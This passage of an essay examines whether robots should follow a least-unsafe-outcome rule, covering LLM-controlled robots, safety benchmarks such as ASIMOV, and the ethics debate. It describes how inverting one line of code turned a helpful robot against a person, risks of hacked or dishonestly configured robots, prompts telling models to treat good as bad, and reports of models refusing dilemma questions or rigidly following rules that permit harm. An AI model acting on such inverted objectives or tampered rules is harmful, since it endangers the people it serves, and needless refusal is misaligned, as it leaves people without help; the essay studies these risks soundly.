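If the robot bumps into somebody, the recorder can't show whether she would otherwise have fallen. The people the robot leaves alone are more informative, because the designer can compare their actual movements with the predictions. Suppose a fleet of robots estimates that 1,000 people each have a 10 per cent chance of falling, which is too low for the robots to intervene, and only two people fall. The designer would expect about 100 falls, so the predictor greatly overestimates the risk. Correcting it could spare many people an unnecessary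 bump, even if the decision code was already perfect.

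## Can a robot controlled by a language model follow such a rule?

The Bristol robots could respond only to hazards that an engineer had already put into the simulation. Many newer robots use a vision-language model, a language model that takes images as well as text. Such a model can recognise a hole, a hot stove or a crying child without anyone listing them beforehand, and it takes its rules in ordinary English. In principle, an engineer could write the least-unsafe-outcome rule as two sentences at the top of the model's instructions. It's much less clear that the robot would follow them, because researchers have hardly tested such robots on choices where every option harms someone.

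### How the models control a robot

Google DeepMind splits control of a robot between two models. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a reasoning model that observes the room, talks to people and plans the steps of a task, and an action model that turns images and instructions into motor commands. The reasoning model predicts danger mostly from patterns it learned in training, which is closer to association than to running a simulator.

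*AutoRT* (2024) was an early version of this arrangement. A vision-language model described the scene, and a language model proposed tasks for the robots to try. Google DeepMind used the system with more than 20 robots in several buildings and collected 77,000 attempts at tasks, some of them under human remote control. The language model also checked its proposals against a "robot constitution", a list of rules about safety and about what the robot's body could do. People wrote the rules by hand, so the list covered only the dangers they had thought of.

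### Writing rules from imagined accidents

In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Pierre Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind had models write the rules instead:

1. They took a frame from a video of a robot or a person doing an everyday task.
2. A vision-language model suggested a change that would make the scene more dangerous, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator made the change.
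3. The first model invented several contexts for the new picture, with good, neutral and bad instructions for each.
4. It wrote rules against the bad instructions, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

A further process kept only those rules from the long list that added something new and caused no ethical conflict. The model could then amend a rule by imagining a case where the rule gave a bad result, rewording the rule to cover it, and repeating this until it found no more such cases. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a companion paper, derived rules from scenes in science fiction.

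Sermanet and colleagues applied the amending process to Asimov's first law, which brought the law closer to the 2014 rule. The model generated the objection that a robot forbidden to injure people might refuse to perform life-saving surgery, and it added an exception for minimising harm.

Most of the generated rules are less helpful in the case of the hole. One constitution tells the robot always to prioritise people's safety, to avoid anything that could cause "harm, distress, or confusion", and to obtain consent before it acts. The first rule favours blocking the woman's path, and the other two count against it. Only the word "always" hints at which rule takes priority. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that their constitutions can contain conflicts and leave resolving them to future work.

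### What the ASIMOV scores measure

The same paper introduced the ASIMOV benchmark. A typical question describes a situation and an instruction, then asks whether the instruction is undesirable or violates the constitution. Some questions come from the altered pictures and others from reports of injuries treated in American emergency departments. The score is the percentage of answers that match people's judgements. The full collection has nearly 3 million instructions, but people labelled only 1,140 of them.

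The model scored 84.3 per cent with the best constitution and 58.6 per cent without one. Those figures average a normal test with one in which the prompt told the model to treat good as bad. In the normal test alone, the best constitution, which was about 300,000 characters long, raised the score only from 83.6 to 87.7 per cent, while the three-word constitution "Do no harm" raised it to 86.3. Written rules therefore seem to help mainly when somebody has tampered with the model. Amending the rules can also lower the score: Asimov's laws averaged 75.1 per cent as he wrote them and 67.7 per cent after ten rounds of amendment.

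In most of the questions, the robot can avoid harm by refusing. For example, if somebody tells a recycling robot to ignore a nearby child and crush the rubbish, it can refuse. A separate set of dilemmas, partly inspired by the trolley problem, comes closer to cases where every option harms someone. But one of its two test sets has only 35 human labels, so a single answer can move the score by almost 3 percentage points. The choice in one printed example is also not hard, since an AI that makes paper clips can either take over the world economy or use a reasonable amount of resources.

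Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, released a second version, ASIMOV-2.0, with questions much closer to what a consequence engine has to work out. In one scenario, a three-year-old has one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth, and the proposed action is to tell her immediately. The largest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at the time did well at recognising dangers in written scenarios but worse at predicting what an action would do about them:

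| Question | Accuracy of the top models |
|---|---|
| Which injury is most likely? | 92.3% |
| Is the danger highly severe? | 88.7% |
| Does the action remove, reduce or increase the risk, or have no effect? | 74% |
| How severe is the likely injury after the action? | 66% |

The least-unsafe-outcome rule depends on the last of these. If a robot rated four actions with 66 per cent accuracy and its errors were independent, it would get all four right only 19 per cent of the time (0.66⁴). The rule needs only the right order, so the robot would choose correctly more often than that. The test doesn't measure how often, because the model rates one action at a time and never has to choose the least harmful.

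### Tests in which somebody loses either way

Researchers have tested language models on many written driving dilemmas. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) describes a car with failed brakes that is about to kill one of two parties, and allows the model to answer only "A" or "B". Without such a restriction, models may not choose at all. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that models frequently refused to answer the Moral Machine's crash questions in initial tests. A refusal that is harmless in a chat window would, in a car without brakes, leave the outcome to whatever the car does when it receives no answer.

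*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that larger models agree more closely with the preferences of visitors to the Moral Machine. This agreement doesn't show that larger models follow rules better, because those visitors preferred to save the young, and a model that obeyed the German ban on weighing age should agree with them less.

The dilemmas written for robots are limited in a different way, because the harms in them are equal by design. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) uses nine of them. In one, a care robot can give a therapy session to a chief executive or to a homeless patient, and whoever misses it will recover more slowly. In another, both parties risk permanent lung damage from smoke. The least-unsafe-outcome rule would rate both options equally, so the answers can show whom a model favours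 but not whether it would choose the smaller harm.

*RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026), the largest household test, uses 8,707 generated pictures of domestic scenes, each with several possible actions. In one, a robot finds water spilled in a hallway and a woman crying against the wall, and it can mop the floor or comfort her. When left to choose, the ten models tested tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines over privacy.

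The researchers then told each model which value to put first. Models chose a matching action 65 to 80 per cent of the time when they already favoured that value, but only 13 to 25 per cent of the time when they had favoured a different one. Choosing at random would have scored about 20 per cent. Misunderstanding the options explains only part of this drop, because even models that correctly identified the value behind an action succeeded at most 29 per cent of the time when told to prioritise a value they had not favoured.

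That suggests two sentences of instructions may not be enough to control a robot. An instruction to minimise injury might work better than these figures suggest, since the models already tend to favour safety, but an instruction to respect somebody's privacy at some cost to safety would probably work badly. The models whose sizes Han and colleagues give were small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may be easier to direct. Training one of the smallest models on the researchers' scenes also raised its score in the conflicting cases from 18 to 78 per cent. However, the researchers had screened out actions that overlooked major safety concerns, so *RobotValues* contains few choices like the one beside the hole.

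*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) comes closer to Asimov's problem of harm through inaction, though its scenarios involve office procedures instead of robots. A model can follow a written approval rule and let an absent person suffer a loss, openly break the rule to prevent the loss, or contact the approver, who will answer too late. The study finds that the restraint models learn in training makes them follow the written rule even when this allows the harm. If the same is true of robots, one instructed to "never block a person's path" might let someone fall rather than step in her way. But the study compared two sets of scenarios that differed in several ways, so it doesn't show exactly how strong the effect is.

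No published study seems to have given a physical robot controlled by a language model a choice between harms to people. *Inspect Robots* (2026) did test six recent models, including OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5, on a real two-armed robot. Each model received four instructions from a set of harmful requests, with 20 trials of each. Refusing was therefore the right answer to all four, and the researchers measured how often each model refused.

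*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of more than 500 works, attributes the limits of safety testing partly to the impossibility of experiments with real harm. That is not much of an obstacle here, because Winfield and colleagues needed only a second e-puck and a virtual hole. Researchers could repeat their trial with a language model in place of the consequence engine, and it would probably be one of the cheaper experiments in the field.

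### How it compares with an explicit rule

A language model is better at recognising unusual dangers. The 2014 robot could not have identified a pill in a child's mouth as a hazard, or worked out that it should tell the grandmother. But the advantage shrinks when the robot has to rely on its cameras. Jindal and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 was 27 per cent less accurate at recognising risks in videos than in written scenarios, and GPT-5 was 40 per cent less accurate. Those models are now a year old. Google DeepMind reports large gains on several safety tests for its 2026 reasoning model, but researchers would need to measure the gap again to know whether it has closed.

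An explicit rule is more consistent than a language model. The filter built by Dennis and colleagues selects the same actions whenever it receives the same harm scores, however anyone describes the scene. A language model may change its answer when only the presentation changes. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents the same dilemmas as text and as video-game-style scenes, and finds that the pictures distract models from the moral decision. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) proposes a stricter test of whether a model keeps one ethical stance when the details of the scenario change slightly. Robot developers could use the same method by moving the hole a few centimetres or changing the colour of the woman's coat.

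An explicit rule also has the advantage of speed. The 2014 engine tested about 30 actions every half second on a laptop. Language models answer safety questions better when they have longer to reason, and a long constitution slows them further. The smaller models that could respond quickly on board a robot generally give worse answers. GPT-5-mini, for instance, scored 19 per cent lower than GPT-5 at judging whether a danger was severe.

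The robot also has to estimate how long it can deliberate before it must act. For the videos in ASIMOV-2.0, Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury, and was off by about 0.75 seconds on average. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about a metre in that time, so a robot relying on such an estimate could easily be too late to stop her from walking off an edge.

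The last difference is how thoroughly anyone can check the choice. A model checker explored all 65,536 combinations of predictions for the filter, but nobody can test every picture and sentence a language model might receive, so engineers have to rely on samples. If a model answered all 319 of ASIMOV-2.0's written injury scenarios correctly, its true error rate on similar scenarios could still be nearly 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

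A language model can at least give an explanation for its decisions. In a live demonstration, Sermanet and colleagues' model rejected using a knife on a hand and cited the rule against harming living things. It also rejected cutting a banana, giving the explanation that the banana was fragile. The explanation makes that mistake easy to find, but a plausible explanation doesn't prove that the stated reason determined the model's decision.

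### Letting the model describe and a fixed rule choose

Designers can try to combine the advantages of a language model and a fixed program by having the model interpret the scene and a short, fixed program make the decision. The governor built by Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut already works this way, but it can only let the arm continue or make it retreat. The separate "safety brain" that Sermanet and colleagues proposed but did not build would also be limited, since it would only check and block instructions.

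Google DeepMind's own products combine layers similarly. The model card for the version that runs on the robot itself (Google DeepMind, 2026) recommends a reasoning model for judging what is safe, conventional controllers for balancing and avoiding collisions, and safety hardware suited to the robot. The reasoning model can also trigger a safe stop when somebody comes too close. Google DeepMind's newest benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe commands and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. Both are sensible things to test, but they only cover when the robot should hold back.

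To follow the least-unsafe-outcome rule, the model would have to fill in a table like the one for the hole, and a filter would then choose an action from it. The model could list the people present and the possible actions, including calling out, and rate the injury each person would suffer under each action as none, minor, moderate or severe. It could also record whether anyone had refused help, which a language model can recognize from speech much more easily than the 2014 robot could have. An engineer could prove properties of the filter and test the model's ratings separately.

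The fixed part still has to be the right rule. *MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark for agents that make a series of decisions, includes an order of priorities: harm as few humans as possible, then as few animals, then avoid harm to the agent itself, then harm as few robots as possible. If a bump counts as harm, the woman by the hole is one harmed human whether the robot bumps into her or lets her fall. No animals are involved, so the choice depends on the robot's own safety, and the robot stands still. Using four grades of injury avoids this mistake, but the rule would still treat a broken hip and a death as equal if the model rated both as severe.

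The filter would also inherit every error in the model's ratings, as it does with a simulator. The developers do not currently offer their models for this kind of work. In the model card for *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users not to use the model for safety-critical applications, including any in which a malfunction could foreseeably lead to death or injury. That would include controlling a robot that deliberately bumps into people to keep them from falling.

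## Should robots be given such a rule at all?

Google DeepMind's restriction covers one model. Some researchers go further and think nobody should put the least-unsafe-outcome rule, or anything like it, into a working robot, whatever software runs it. Alan Winfield, who helped write the rule, has leaned toward this view since 2018.

### The case for acting on a prediction

In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen asked whether people have a moral imperative to build ethical robots. Winfield reads their answer as a qualified yes. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins oppose such machines in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018), but they quote an earlier statement of the argument for them. In it, Allen, Wallach and Iva Smit say that the more kinds of places a machine can work in by itself, the more it will need its own "ethical subroutines."

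Winfield's 2014 argument starts with a person about to walk into a hole in the pavement. If you saw her, you would probably intervene. He points out that this takes more than being a good person, because you also have to predict what is about to happen to her. A delivery robot with a consequence engine can predict the fall too, but it will continue its delivery if its designers have given it no way to act on the prediction.

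In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), eight contributors reply separately to van Wynsberghe and Robbins. One of them, the philosopher Fabio Fossa, argues that if a job calls for moral judgement when a person does it, a machine that does the whole job must either handle that part somehow or leave it undone. A human courier who saw the woman near the hole would shout to warn her. If a company replaces the courier with a robot that only avoids collisions, the street has one fewer person who would help her.

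In the same paper, Susan and Michael Anderson give an example very similar to the hole example. A robot looking after a young child might be right to push him down, hurting him slightly, to stop him running in front of a speeding car. Few parents would want the robot to do nothing.

How much this matters depends on how often a robot will be the only one able to prevent an accident, and nobody seems to have measured that.

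### A guessing game with one line changed

Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed how easily someone could turn a helpful robot against the person it is meant to help. They used two NAO robots, one as an assistant and one as a proxy human, and marked two spots on the floor as buttons. The assistant knew which button earned a reward and which earned a penalty, but the proxy had to guess.

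About once a second, the assistant worked out which button the proxy was heading for and simulated five options: do nothing, walk to either button, or point at either button. It assumed that the proxy would go to whichever button the assistant pointed at. It scored the predicted positions using the curve from the earlier NAO trials, this time applied to the distance from the wrong button. A robot standing on the wrong button scored 0.08, and one a metre or more away scored nearly 1.

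Each option now had one score for the proxy and one for the assistant. A single line of code turned these into the value that the assistant tried to maximise. The preprint, *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016), gives the three versions of that line:

| Version | Value of an option | When the proxy headed for the correct button | When it headed for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
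| Helpful | The proxy's score | Assistant did nothing | Assistant pointed to the correct button, and the proxy switched |
| Competitive | The assistant's own score | Assistant went to the correct button and blocked the proxy | Assistant went to the correct button and let the proxy lose |
| Aggressive | Minus the proxy's score | Assistant pointed to the wrong button, and the proxy switched | Assistant did nothing |

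The minus sign works because −0.08 is higher than −1, so the aggressive assistant prefers whatever puts the proxy on the wrong button. The least-unsafe-outcome rule has the same weakness. If somebody changed "least unsafe" to "most unsafe", the robot at the hole would choose one of the three actions that let the woman fall. If she were walking away safely, it might do something worse and chase her, because catching up and colliding with her would score 4 and every other action would score 0.

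Vanderelst and Winfield call their result "hardly surprising", and it was predictable from the code. The proxy followed the false directions because they had programmed it to follow directions, so the game is not evidence of how easily a robot could fool a person. It does illustrate their main point that a robot needs the same knowledge to hurt someone as to help them.

They describe three ways this could go wrong outside the laboratory. A dishonest manufacturer could build in behaviour that exploits customers, much as Volkswagen cheated on diesel emissions. An owner or technician could choose bad settings, by mistake or on purpose. Worst of all, a hacker could change the rules for a whole fleet of driverless cars at once.

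They would prevent bad settings by giving robots no adjustable settings. That would also stop a woman from telling her robot to leave her alone when she climbs a ladder. A designer could instead let owners switch rescues off but not reverse them.

Vanderelst and Winfield suggest protecting the rules from hackers by encrypting them or making the robot check them with a secure server. A failed check disables the whole robot in the 2016 preprint, but in the 2018 version it disables only the ethical rules and the robot keeps running. The 2018 design is safer for a car in moving traffic, although anyone who could block the connection to the server could stop the robot from rescuing people. Vanderelst and Winfield doubt that either encryption or the server check would stop a determined hacker who was prepared to steal the keys.

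### Is the ethical rule the weak point?

This trick also works on robots without an ethical layer. Many navigation programs predict where people will walk and penalize paths that come too close. If somebody reverses the sign of the penalty, the robot steers towards people. So the misuse argument, if accepted in full, counts against every robot that predicts human movement, including those that do so only to keep out of the way.

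Vanderelst and Winfield argue that a robot without explicit ethics is much harder to turn into a weapon, because explicit rules concentrate a robot's behaviour in a few places that an attacker can find. This is plausible for a robot whose safeguards are spread across thousands of lines of code, but less so for a planner that already reduces everything to a single cost function. Explicit rules may even help with language models, since Google DeepMind's written constitutions made the most difference when a prompt told the model to treat good as bad.

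The rule does, however, add two dangers. It can send the robot to places its ordinary task would never take it. And a robot that is allowed to bump into people needs looser collision avoidance, the safeguard that would otherwise limit what an attacker could do with it.

A designer could restore some of that protection with a hardware speed limit that the ethical layer cannot change. A 20-kilogram robot has 40 joules of kinetic energy at 2 metres per second, but only 2.5 joules at 0.5 metres per second. However, in two seconds the slower robot covers 1 metre instead of 4, so it would miss many of the rescues that justified the rule. A car limited to a speed at which deliberate collisions were harmless would be too slow to be useful as a car. The argument from misuse is therefore much stronger against putting such rules in cars than in small delivery robots.

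### How Winfield changed his mind

Winfield has changed his mind twice, first about whether anyone could build an ethical robot and then about whether anyone should. In his 2025 talk, he says that until 2014 he thought building one was impossible. He changed his mind after considering very simple ethical behaviour, such as stopping someone from falling into a hole, and realising that the simulators roboticists already used could make the necessary predictions.

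For the next few years he was in favour. In Robohub's *Ethical robots some technical and ethical challenges*, a talk he gave before the team built the robot, he conceded that the robot probably wouldn't satisfy a moral philosopher but argued for trying anyway. In a video for the World Economic Forum's *How to build an ethical robot* (2016), he asked whether people who can build even minimally ethical robots are "morally compelled to do so". *Engineering Moral Machines*, a seminar report he co-wrote with Fisher, List and others, calls giving robots ethical norms an increasingly urgent challenge.

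The 2016 preprint of the guessing-game paper advocated ethical robots, provided that legislation constrained their makers. The 2018 version reports the same three experiments but expresses "serious doubts" about putting ethical decision-making into real safety-critical robots such as driverless cars. Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018) describes the change in view: "Two years ago I thought the benefits of ethical robots outweighed the risks ..."

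Since the experiments were the same, the risk of hacking seems to have changed his mind. The preprint mentions hackers only in passing, whereas the 2018 paper treats them as the most serious risk. Neither version estimates how likely such an attack is or how many injuries the robots might prevent, so he changed his judgement of the risk without measuring it.

In his part of the 2019 paper by Poulsen and colleagues, Winfield treats ethical robots as a scientific question about whether a computer can model moral behaviour at all, and says he remains sceptical about using them in the real world. In his 2025 talk, whose title ends "and why we probably shouldn't", he says that no ethical robots are in real-world use and that there probably won't be any for some years. He also considers it far more pressing to settle how people should design and use robots than to give robots their own ethics.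 In notes for another talk, posted that June, he wrote that he feared "human stupidity much more than artificial intelligence". He was discussing whether AI threatens humanity's existence, but the remark also fits his worry about robots, since all three risks he described in 2018 come from people.

### Does a robot know enough to step in?

The robot ethicist Amanda Sharkey objects that robots aren't competent to make such choices. She asks how a robot could recognise harm, especially psychological harm or harm that shows up much later, let alone foresee everything that might follow from acting or not acting. She thinks people should keep robots out of roles that call for moral understanding, such as minding children, and that this is more responsible than trying to make robots moral.

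Sharkey wrote in 2017, before language models controlled robots. Those models recognise many dangers that the Bristol robots could not, though in the 2025 tests they were worse at judging what an intervention would achieve. Newer models may do better. But even a very accurate robot could often intervene needlessly, because very few of the people it meets are in danger.

Suppose a fleet of robots passes a million people, 100 of whom are about to fall. The robots detect 99 per cent of the real dangers and raise a false alarm for 1 per cent of everyone else. They flag 99 people correctly and 9,999 wrongly, so they intervene needlessly about 101 times for each rescue. To reach one needless intervention per rescue, they would have to cut false alarms to about 1 in 10,000 people who are not in danger.

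These figures make the rule very hard to defend if the robot steps in by bumping into people. A robot that calls out "mind the hole" instead would give 101 unnecessary warnings, which are a nuisance but probably acceptable if they prevent a serious fall. The competence argument is therefore strongest against bumping into people, which is the action that made the rule controversial.

Sharkey also says that stopping a proxy from falling into a hole is a matter of safety, not ethics. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins agree with her that researchers should call such machines safe instead of moral. But if preventing a fall is ordinary safety engineering, a robot doesn't need moral understanding to do it, any more than a smoke alarm does. It needs judgement when it has to hurt someone or override their wishes.

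*Do We Need Ethical AI?* (2019), a Conscious Entities blog post replying to Sharkey, argues that where there is no law and people are unsure what is right, nobody can be very worried that a robot will choose wrongly. This goes too far, because people who disagree about which of two proxies the e-puck should have saved can still agree that it was wrong to dither and save neither. The post argues more convincingly that the research should continue because it may teach people something about ethics even if nobody uses the robots. Sharkey accepts that it might.

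Some philosophers think better sensors and models could never answer the objection. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* (2026) argues that a virtuous person acts for the right reasons, and that an artificial agent can't, even if it behaves exactly as she would, because it has no experience of the situation. That may be a good reason not to admire the robot, but its reasons make no difference to the woman by the hole, who needs it to stop her falling.

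### Who answers for the injury?

Suppose a robot bumps into the woman and she breaks her wrist. One company wrote the rule, another trained the software that predicted her fall, and a delivery firm chose the route. Each company can blame the others or say that the robot decided.

The last excuse is the easiest to reject. The Andersons think it is good that such machines lack the qualities that would make them morally responsible, because blame for what the machines do then falls on their designers and builders. Philosophers still argue about whether machines can be responsible. *Moral zombies* (2021) holds that algorithms are not moral agents, while *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (2021) challenges the usual view that robots cannot be responsible as people are. Whichever side is right, a robot has no money, so somebody else will have to pay the woman's medical bills.

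Dividing the blame among the companies is harder, but an explicit rule helps. Somebody chose to score a collision at 4 and a fall at 10, and an ethical black box can record which prediction the robot acted on. If the same behaviour came from training on millions of examples, there might be no single choice for an investigator to find.

Calling these robots ethical may blur responsibility more than the rule does, and the label would be easy to change. Sharkey worries that it encourages people to forget that they decided to deploy the machine.

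Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think that the burden of proof lies with those who want to build moral machines, and they reject the usual reasons for doing so. They answer the claim that such machines are inevitable by distinguishing between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role in it. Their example is Corti, software that listens to emergency calls and estimates the chance that a caller is having a heart attack. Lives depend on it, but a human operator still decides what to do. They are right that this works well for emergency calls, where an operator is already on the line, but there may be nobody beside the hole except the robot.

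They answer the argument that moral machines would prevent harm by saying that engineers already prevent it with safety features and limits on where people use a machine. Lawnmowers have blade guards, for example, and people keep chainsaws out of nurseries. But no guard on a robot will stop the woman from falling into a hole, because the robot isn't the source of that danger.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins describe a woman who has been drinking and tries to drive away from a violent partner, but the breathalyser in her car detects the alcohol and the engine won't start. They use the case to show how hard it is to say what a machine should do when it can overrule a person. But the breathalyser is a fixed default of the kind they prefer. It fails her because it checks only for alcohol, not for the threat from her partner.

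They also point out that people cannot argue that these machines need ethics because nobody can predict what they will do, and still ask the public to trust them. This criticism is fair for some robots, but not for a short filter if a model checker has explored every choice it can make. They call for a moratorium on selling robots marketed as able to reason ethically, while research continues. Winfield replied in 2019 that a moratorium was premature because nobody had started to develop such robots commercially.

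### What could people do instead?

The simplest alternative is to restrict where robots work. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins give the example of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, whose moves even its designers may not be able to predict. This unpredictability causes no ethical problem because AlphaGo can only play Go. Similarly, a robot in a fenced-off warehouse will never meet a stranger beside a hole. Keeping robots off the pavement would prevent all the harm they might do there, but people walking past the hole could still fall in.

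Removing the hazard is usually better. Suppose a delivery robot passes the hole twice a day and is close enough to help for 30 seconds each time. That is one minute of the day's 1,440, so if falls happen at random times, the robot has a chance of preventing about one in 1,440. A barrier works all day and doesn't collide with anyone. The robot would probably be most useful if it reported the hole, and perhaps parked beside it with its lights flashing until somebody came. Neither requires it to predict where anyone is walking. But people can't put a barrier around every hazard, and some hazards, such as speeding cars, move.

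A person could also take over, and the Andersons recommend keeping people involved when there is no agreement about what is right. This suits slow decisions, such as whether a patient should have another painkiller, but not emergencies. Ben Byford, another contributor to the 2019 paper, cites research suggesting that it "may be overly optimistic" to expect people to stay alert in a car that drives itself. A remote operator has the same difficulty and must also connect to the robot first, by which time the woman may have fallen.

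Adam Poulsen, the paper's lead author, proposes a compromise in which safety features always take priority over ethical decisions. His example is an autonomous wheelchair that lets an impatient user take the controls, because her independence matters, but locks her out if she is about to hit something. A robot built this way could call out to the woman by the hole or fetch help, but it could not bump into her, because collision avoidance would take priority. That would remove most of the danger from misuse and false alarms, but the robot would let her fall if she didn't hear the warning.

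Somebody has to decide beforehand what the robot may do, and the public could have a say. Winfield thinks that if ethical robots ever became practical, public consultation should come first, followed by stricter oversight and more transparency than ordinary robots need. Alejandro Rosas, also writing in the 2019 paper, would have the law settle what a driverless car does in a dilemma, so that the car only has to establish the facts. Germany has partly done this with its ban on weighing people by personal characteristics. Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 148* (2026) introduces Winfield as a co-author of new standards on ethical risk assessment and transparency.

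Rules of this kind largely keep the least-unsafe-outcome rule, but a single company no longer decides its contents. To write one for pavements, a public body would have to say whether a robot may touch a person who hasn't asked for help, and how many people it may bump into by mistake for each fall it prevents. At present a manufacturer could settle both questions in private, and the people on the pavement might never learn the answers.
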